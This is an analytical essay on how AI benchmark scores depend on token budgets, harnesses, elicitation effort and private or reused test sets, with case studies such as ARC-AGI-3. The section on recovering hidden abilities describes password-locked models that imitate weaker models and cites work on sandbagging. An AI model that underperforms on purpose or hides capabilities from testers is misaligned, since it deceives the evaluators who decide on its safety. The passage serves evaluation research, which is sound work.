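The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little when it gets no useful feedback.

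These scores describe the upper range of performance, since an attempt counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added only 9.3 points without feedback, but 25.2 points when the harness identified wrong answers using an answer key, which is not available in ordinary use.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget, B. If y(B) is the score at that budget, the recent rate of growth is

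g = ( y(B) − y(B/2) ) / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They regard a score as having levelled off if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench. But with 86 tasks and five attempts at each under the same conditions, two late successes are enough to put a model above the threshold. A result of "still improving" therefore does not always promise a large gain from more tokens.

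Small token budgets have a greater effect on estimates of how long a task a model can complete. In AISI and METR data, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best recent models can complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. The larger budget also makes progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

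Token budgets appear to matter less for some software tasks. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its preliminary time estimate for the model barely changed. Results can also differ between models on the same task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in tests on two simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack. But when McFadyen and colleagues examined five models' results on that attack, the oldest and the newest had levelled off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was already completing most of the steps.

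A tester therefore has to find a suitable token budget for each type of task and model. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

### Recovering a known hidden ability

Usually, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. To create a case where this was known, Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability themselves, by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples.

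On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information.

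The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the model scored higher than Llama 7B but lower than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used. This could be a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write examples as good as the best answers those models can produce.

A tester who can recognise correct answers but cannot write them can use reinforcement learning instead. The model produces many answers, and the tester trains it on the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability but worked less well for mathematics, because the model was imitating a very weak mathematician and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

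Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a small experiment, models that learned the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those that learned it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

### Estimates of the gap since 2023

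In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much elicitation can improve a model's performance. They reviewed techniques such as prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and expressed each gain in terms of training computation. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

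Most of the techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied only to one type of task. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so the figures do not show how much anyone could improve a current model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later estimated a gain of about 10 from step-by-step reasoning on three science and mathematics tests.

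METR (2024) compared how much OpenAI and METR, an outside team, each raised GPT-4's score on 195 tasks that METR had not used to build its harnesses. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the original GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks in a simple harness. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%. METR's additions, including better tools and a second model that chose among possible actions, raised it to 38%, but this last increase was not statistically significant.

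Later comparisons of harnesses give different estimates of the remaining gap. METR's 2026 study estimated the length of tasks that models could complete in its own simple harnesses and in the developers' products. It found no significant difference between Claude Code and METR's harness for Opus 4.5, or between Codex and METR's harness for GPT-5. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that involve web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but Opus 4.7 gained more from a better harness on these questions than the smaller Claude models did.

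The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the harness design. The harness with the lowest score had a different web tool from the other two, and Starace had turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. He also left out runs spoiled by a software fault, and when he counted those as failures, the gap was 14 points. Together, the two studies suggest that competent harnesses can perform about equally well, and that large gaps are more likely when a harness lacks something the task needs.

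### What a safety team and a buyer need to know

A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to estimate the most the model could do. METR points out that thieves could steal the model and fine-tune it, and that users of a popular product will try far more prompts than any tester can. It adds that outsiders may worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail particular tests while keeping most of the dangerous ability.

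Testers should therefore put in as much effort as a serious attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' safety policies partly on this point. It gave one policy half marks because the policy named methods such as fine-tuning but did not explain why they would match an attacker's efforts.

An attacker can also keep trying after failed attempts. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs about $100 on average. AISI and its partner, the security company Irregular, calculate this cost per success at different budgets. As the budget grows, the cost per success should fall at first, because longer runs begin to succeed, and then rise when the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker and a reasonable one for a tester, although a well-funded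 attacker might spend more.

A business that answers customers' questions usually gets one try with each customer, so before buying a model it needs to know how often the first answer is right, with the product's normal settings and at a price it can afford. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in each attempt, which they consider closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

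Both kinds of score need a description of the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that, without that description, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Can a low score ever count as evidence?

Anyone who dislikes a low score can object that a better prompt or a larger budget would have raised it. If testers always accept this objection, they can never conclude from a result that a model is unable to do something.

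Testers can avoid this by making a narrower claim and setting its terms in advance. They can say that a model will succeed at a certain attack less than 5% of the time with a stated budget and amount of tuning, rather than that it cannot carry out the attack. In its example protocol, METR (2024) sets the token budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of paying a person to do it. If the team wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, it repeats the tests until the confidence interval, corrected for early stopping, lies below that threshold. If the interval does not fall below the threshold, the team treats the model as dangerous.

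The separate test set protects against the opposite error, a gain that comes only from fitting the prompt to the development tasks. OpenAI could strengthen its result in the same way, by keeping its two settings fixed while ARC Prize measures the gain on the semi-private games.

Testers can also check the elicitation method. METR suggests trying it on a password-locked model. If the method fails to recover an ability that the model is known to have, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

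Some uncertainty will remain, so METR recommends adding a safety margin for improvements that others may discover later. It also suggests that a second team try to beat the first team's score. If the second team succeeds easily, the original estimate was too low. If several teams fail despite good access and large budgets, the low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Their failures don't rule out a prompt that nobody has found, but a release decision can be based on what attackers with realistic resources are likely to achieve.

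## How the harness changes comparisons between models

If a new harness adds 10 points to every model's score, the old scores are out of date but the ranking still holds. The ranking may change if the harness adds 20 points to one model and none to another. Some of the difference between two scores is also due to chance, and would change if the tester ran the same test again.

### A shared lift, an interaction and noise

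Statisticians separate these effects by writing the score of a model in a harness as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the difference between a harness's average score across all models and the overall average. The interaction is how far a model-harness pair scores above or below the sum of the overall average and these two effects, and noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

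The invented scores below show two models in a plain harness and in two possible replacements.

| | Plain harness | Replacement that helps both equally | Replacement that suits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points | −10 points |

Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points, and both are then retested with a different harness. A's new lead is its old lead plus A's gain minus B's gain, so any gain that both models share cancels out. B can overtake A only by gaining over 10 points more than A does, which would require an interaction between model and harness, meaning that the change of harness affects the two models differently. A smaller interaction in B's favor would narrow A's lead without reversing the order.

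Noise can also rank the weaker model first. Suppose two models have true scores of 60% and 58%, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run each, the weaker model scores higher about 24% of the time. Averaging over many runs corrects this error, but not a reversal caused by an interaction between model and harness.

Zhang and colleagues report scores on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that tests many models in shared harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. Both models dropped 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in either harness. A third model, o4-mini, dropped nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the others, which suggests that the harness's effect depends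 on the model.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize used both of its harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The Standard harness is minimal, and a model keeps only its own notes. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and condensing conversations for this test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
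|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, but they were achieved at different effort levels. When both harnesses used the same effort level, the Provider Adapter's advantage ranged from 35.9 points at max effort to 80.5 points at low effort.

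Raising the reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again when its earlier reasoning was gone, which is likely one reason that thinking longer before each move helps more in the Standard harness. Another likely reason for the gap is that the Provider Adapter score, at 98%, could hardly rise. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that reasoning effort makes almost no difference on these games.

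In one exception to the pattern, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. The ARC Prize Foundation does not explain why. Its testing policy is to run each setting only once, so the table cannot show whether this 18-point difference would reappear in another run. It also cannot show which effort level is best in the Provider Adapter, where five of the six scores lie between 98.0% and 99.9%.

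The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort, and the max setting was the cheapest in each harness. This is probably largely because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves and so makes fewer paid requests. ARC Prize also found that, on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

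Each of the twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the testing policy's limit for one run. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems below that amount, so the foundation seems to have made an exception. At retail prices, the twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, and repeating each five times would cost well over a million dollars.

The harness also affects comparisons with people. At max effort in the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that the model matched and surpassed people in action efficiency, but this conclusion applies to the model with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, its best score was 62.7%, so it failed levels or needed many more actions.

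Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Her own outlet, The Next Web, had published the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. The article's title overstates the harness's effect, because a 55-point improvement in an unchanged harness has to come mainly from the model.

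### The December 2026 standings

Faisal reports newer scores from the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness. Faisal gives no Provider Adapter score for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
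| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter and by 20.5 points in the other harness. The Provider Adapter raised Gemini's score by 47.7 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 29.7, which took GPT-6.2 Astra to the maximum score. Because GPT-6.2 Astra could not have scored higher, a harder set of games would be needed to show whether the Provider Adapter helps Gemini more.

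The ceiling would also limit how informative a Provider Adapter score for Fable 5.2 could be. If Fable 5.2 scored 98%, it would rank below GPT-6.2 Astra with the Provider Adapter and above it with the Standard harness. This reversal would be weak evidence about which model plays better, because it would rest on a 2-point gap between single runs near the ceiling.

The Standard harness still separates the three models, with 31 points between first and last. Its scores partly reflect how well a model chooses and writes notes for itself. Fable 5.2 may lead because it understands the games better, because it keeps better notes, or both. Giving all three models the same complete record of past moves would help separate the two skills.

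### A grid of three models and three harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark with unusual demands on memory. Researchers measure how much harnesses matter on other benchmarks with a factorial design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two runs per combination. Their minimal harness doesn't compress the context or retry failed tool calls. The improved harness does both, and the full harness also makes the model check its work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

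| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models within one harness differed by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of each model's three scores across harnesses, which averages 18.48. The variance between models in the same harness averages 2.37, so harnesses accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models.

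The gains from the better harnesses are too large and too consistent to be noise, but the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate. This makes the differences between models small and those between harnesses large. They say that the ratio is not universal.

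Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals, where two models change places between two harnesses. Three models and three harnesses give nine combinations of a model pair and a harness pair, and six of these show a reversal, the maximum possible. The paper presents this as evidence of an interaction between model and harness, but chance could easily produce it. If the models were equally good and only chance ordered them in each harness, six reversals would still appear 47% of the time.

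Earlier repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues on the full SWE-bench Verified suggest that, with 100 tasks and two runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 1.6 to 4.4 points. Most differences between models in this grid are no larger than that. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the best model depends on the harness, though it is good evidence that the harness affects scores.

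Zhang and colleagues also cite a SWE-bench Pro case in which adding a search tool changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But by their own figures, the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model. If both models had the tool, such similar gains could reverse their order only if their scores had been within about a tenth of a point of each other.

### Ten models in seven harnesses

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, testing ten models in seven existing harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. The 274 general tasks imitate office and software work. In one, the agent collects documents from a group of people. A revised résumé replaces an older one, but the declaration that came with the older one remains valid. A program checks parts of the finished work and gives partial credit, but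 a run that breaks a safety rule, for instance by disclosing sensitive data, scores zero.

For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1% in OpenCode and 25.9% in Goose. Within each harness, the best and worst models differed by at least 10.9 points. The model usually mattered more than the harness here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

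Much of the contradiction disappears when the models are equally close in ability. The eight of the ten models that ran on companies' servers have average scores within 5 points of each other. For these eight, Zhang and colleagues' method gives an average variance of 4.3 between harnesses and 4.5 between models, so harness and model mattered about equally. Adding one weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, changes the figures to 4.8 and 15.0, and the choice of model then appears to matter three times as much as the harness. Such a ratio therefore applies only to the models and harnesses tested.

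The ranking was more stable at the top than in the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol came first among the ten models in six of the seven harnesses, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second in Codex and eighth in OpenClaw. Someone choosing between two mid-ranked models might therefore have reached a different answer in a different harness.

Interactions between model and harness were easier to see in the share of tasks that a model completed in full. Qwen3.8-27B completed 33.2% of the tasks in OpenCode and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.0%, but in Hermes Sol completed 32.1% and Qwen 25.2%. The difference between the two models' scores therefore changed by 13 points from one harness to the other. That is about 2.4 standard errors, more than chance usually produces, although some large changes can occur by chance among so many pairs.

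Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, so they could not measure noise directly. They instead checked whether interactions between model and harness carried over to other tasks. They chose the best harness for each model on one part of the tasks, then compared it on the remaining tasks with one harness shared by all models. Choosing harnesses individually raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. Most of the apparent interactions in average scores were therefore too small or too unstable to be useful once all models ran in a good common harness.

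### Why the studies disagree

Some of the largest gaps arise because the harness does not suit the model. Goose offers a command line and a tool for reading images, but Qwen3.8-27B often tried to call a file-reading tool that did not exist, while other models used the command line. Yao and colleagues found this error on 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected. Even if Qwen lost every point on those tasks because of the error, that would explain only about 13 points of the 39-point gap between its scores in Goose and OpenCode. In other runs, Qwen made the right decisions in Goose but never wrote the files that the task required.

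A faulty harness can also lower scores for nearly every model. Six of the ten models scored lowest with Nanobot. In 38 of 237 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot replaced a tool's output with a notice about condensed text before the model had read the output. For the eight models on companies' servers, the average scores of the other six harnesses are within 1.4 points of each other. This agrees with METR's comparison of competent harnesses and means that one poor harness can make a study report a large harness effect.

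It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Starace's results for the Claude models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than the models in either study, and its score still changed by 36 points between harnesses at the same effort. Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the problem, because even a very capable model cannot use information that the harness does not provide.

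The type of task probably explains more. A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves, and the harness determines what information carries over from one move to the next. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 9 and 15 requests per task in six of the seven harnesses, so less information had to carry over. The same two harnesses can also rank differently on different types of task. On the 71 tasks that required recovering from problems, Gemma-4-31B scored 16.0 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose. On the other tasks, the difference was 3.3 points.

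Some apparent differences between harnesses may come from small samples. Yao and colleagues also tested seven of the models on 26 tasks that involved images or other media. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score can be as large as 10 points. Kimi-K3 scored 72.7% in OpenClaw and 28.1% in Codex, a gap too large to be due to chance, but the 14-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in its best and worst harnesses could easily be noise.

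A better experiment would test several models from each of two generations on both short and long tasks, with at least five runs per combination. It would use only harnesses that pass a basic check with every model. It could show whether newer models depend less on the harness, which none of these studies can do, and it would separate interactions between models and harnesses from noise.

### One common harness or each maker's own

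ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because the shared interface makes scores comparable across companies, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A common harness also keeps differences in engineering effort out of the comparison. If one company spends a year improving its context management and another spends a week, their scores in their own harnesses will reflect that difference as well as differences between the models.

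A common harness is also easier to inspect. With the Standard harness, outsiders can read the notes a model carries from one move to the next. The reasoning preserved in the Provider Adapter is hidden even from ARC Prize, so the foundation can label the result but cannot check what the model carried forward.

Using the same harness for every model can still favor some models over others. Companies train their models to work with particular tools and memory features, so a minimal interface puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain engineers tuned for one model and that produced a lower score with another. A tester who develops the common harness with one company's models may unintentionally give those models an advantage.

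Comparing models with people does not settle which harness to use either. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to test people and AI under the same procedure. Human testers remembered their thoughts between moves. Models can do this in the Provider Adapter but not in the Standard harness. However, the testers had no scratch pad, while the Standard harness lets models keep written notes.

Companies' own harnesses are closer to what customers use and often give higher scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in a harness from its maker, xAI, according to Zhang and colleagues. Yao and colleagues cite *AgencyBench*, a 2026 benchmark on which proprietary models did best in their makers' own systems.

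A tester cannot assume that a model will perform best in its maker's harness. On the 274 general tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both had their second-lowest score in OpenAI's Codex, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in Anthropic's Claude Code. On the 26 tasks with images and other media, however, Codex was the best harness for Sol and Terra. Codex is mainly a coding program, so it may suit some of the office tasks poorly.

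A company may also adjust its harness to a benchmark if it can see the results and try again. The ARC Prize Foundation limits this through its policy, which states that its evaluations are not a development tool and that companies should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback.

A common harness is the better default for ranking models, provided the tester first checks that each model can use its tools and memory properly. If testers also publish scores from the makers' own harnesses, as ARC Prize now does, readers can see whether the ranking depends on the harness. A clear lead in both is much stronger evidence that a model is better than a lead in only one. If the order changes, the results suggest that each model is better under certain conditions.

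### What a comparison has to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card", a structured description of the harness software. The card lists the running environment and budgets, the tools and their error messages, and how the harness selects and shortens the context. It also covers the rules for retrying and stopping, the records the harness keeps, the checks on the model's output, and the permissions, including any actions a person must approve. Readers can use the cards to locate the differences between two systems without requiring everyone to use the same design.

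To support a claim about how much models matter relative to harnesses, they recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules, and reporting the number of ranking reversals. Their own grid shows that this number needs to be reported alongside repeated runs, because equally good models can produce many reversals by chance.

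The ARC Prize Foundation already publishes much of this information. It makes its harness code and model settings public, names the harness with each result, and requires the settings to list any extra tools, such as code execution. It also provides replays of every game with ARC-AGI-3 results. Its policy requires it to disclose and explain the omission of any reasoning effort level, for instance because requests kept timing out. The main gap is the lack of repeated runs, which is understandable given the cost of the games.

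Yao and colleagues list the version number of each harness, because an update can change how it handles memory or tools. Comparisons also depend on how incomplete runs are scored. ARC Prize counts tasks with no output as incorrect on its leaderboard, so a technical failure can look like a lack of ability. A tester who reports the best of several settings should say how many there were, as ARC Prize does by printing all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's results.

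Two models cannot be ranked by their scores if they ran in different harnesses and nobody has measured the harness's effect, or if they worked on different items. On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation considers a system's public and semi-private scores in good agreement when they differ by up to 15 points, so a smaller gap between one model's public score and another's semi-private score is little evidence that either model is better. An average that includes partial credit also cannot be compared with a percentage of fully completed tasks, and a difference smaller than the run-to-run noise does not show which model is better.

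Scores from different harnesses can still help a buyer choose between complete products, if both products attempt the buyer's own tasks with the same budget and grader. For the models themselves, the December ARC-AGI-3 scores that Faisal reports allow a direct comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra only in the Standard harness, where Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% comes from a different harness, so comparing it with Fable's 81.2% would reverse the ranking.

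## Private and refreshed test sets

GPT-6 Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from games that the ARC Prize Foundation has not published. Hiding the items is a common defence against training on the test. Some benchmark makers instead keep replacing their items. Both methods make it harder for a model to recall answers, but they do less to stop a developer from training it on similar tasks or learning from the scores.

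### The argument for hiding the items

The case for a private test rests on four claims:

1. Published items find their way into training data, or into the tuning of prompts and harnesses.
2. This raises scores without making the model more capable in general.
3. Hiding the items prevents it.
4. The hidden items measure the ability that people want to know about.

There is good evidence that published test items reach training data. Besides the score drops on fresh copies of old tests, Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

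Whether this leaves general capability unchanged depends on what the model learns. A memorised answer is useless elsewhere, but practice on a type of task can teach a real skill. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned the same small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training material. On ArenaHard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from the site and a language model as the judge, the win rate against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training material. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

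The gain therefore did not carry over to academic questions. But MMLU is very different from people's everyday questions, which a model can get better at answering without learning new facts. Prompts from users of a different website would have been a better test of whether the skill was general.

Keeping test items secret or replacing them often does not make them measure the right thing. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, but they reflect the interests of its users, many of whom are software developers. Singh and colleagues note that a released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so it cannot show how well a model handles a long report. Private items can be just as narrow. The puzzle systems that did well on ARC-AGI's private sets could do little else.

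### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

A developer who never sees a test item can still learn something from each score. Suppose a hidden test has 500 items and a developer submits 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points, so some variants will score above 70% by luck. If the developer publishes only the best result, it will be too high on average. With independent errors, the expected excess grows with the number of variants:

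| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points |

The variants are equally good, and the chosen one would on average score 70% on 500 new items. The excess grows slowly, because each doubling of the number of variants adds less than the one before.

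In practice, variants of one model tend to fail the same items, so their errors are correlated. Luck that they share cannot help one variant beat another. If the correlation is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 variants would score about 1.9 points too high instead of 3.8.

Someone who designs submissions to extract information can learn much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where contestants receive the test questions, submit a list of answers and see their score. Suppose the hidden answers are 4,000 yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by chance. The attacker keeps those lists and, for each question, takes the answer that most of them give. This majority vote adds up the lists' small advantages, so the combined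 list should score about 61% on the leaderboard, but the attacker would still be expected to get only 50% of new questions right.

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. It shows a contestant a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a certain margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Small lucky improvements then reveal almost nothing. For k submissions and n test items, and leaving out constant factors, they proved that the worst-case errors are

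ordinary leaderboard: at least √(k / n)

Ladder: at most (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on 4,000 items multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only about 1.1.

The random-answer attack requires hundreds of scores and control over each answer, so it is not a realistic threat to a benchmark that tests each new model a few times. But a company can release the best-scoring of several variants without controlling individual answers or intending to cheat.

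### What repeated use did to older benchmarks

The theory describes the worst case, and in practice repeated use has often done little harm. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle calculated the public leaderboard from 3,600 test samples and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the final samples than on the public ones, whereas overfitting to the public leaderboard should have made them do worse. Chance could explain the difference. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

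*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test set for CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark of small labelled pictures that developers had used for years to compare and adjust their models. The models that did best on the old test had a larger lead on the new one, and the researchers concluded that tuning to the old test's results had not caused overfitting.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for the larger ImageNet collection, closely following the original procedure for choosing and labelling pictures. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, which Recht and colleagues suggest were slightly harder. Overfitting could also lower accuracy, but if developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test, the later gains should have carried over least. The order of the models barely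 changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

These results are reassuring about repeated use of a test, but they apply only partly to language models. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the highest score among 20 equally good model variants would be less than half a point too high, even if their errors were independent. Many current benchmarks have a few hundred items or fewer. The image models also learned from a separate training set, whereas a language model's training data may include the test itself.

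### 27 private variants before a release

Choosing the best variant became a public controversy in April 2025, when Singh and colleagues published their study of Chatbot Arena. The site turns votes into ratings by estimating a strength π for each model, such that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

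The researchers collected votes between January and March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their makers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested 10 on the main leaderboard. The companies did not have to publish results for variants they decided not to release.

Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates ratings, but they are inconsistent about how much. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. More variants should produce a larger gain, so these figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

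They also ran a small experiment on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model as if they were different. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### The operators' reply

In its published response, Arena, as the site is now called, disputed the size of the effect. It objected that the researchers had chosen how much their simulated models varied, and that this choice determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 equally good variants after 3,000 votes added about 11 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 14 points, since the standard error of a rating is about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents.

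Arena also correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, but this does not answer the objection to selective publication, because a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from chance differences. Each rating in that experiment had a standard error of about 11 points, so publishing the better of the two would add about 6 points on average.

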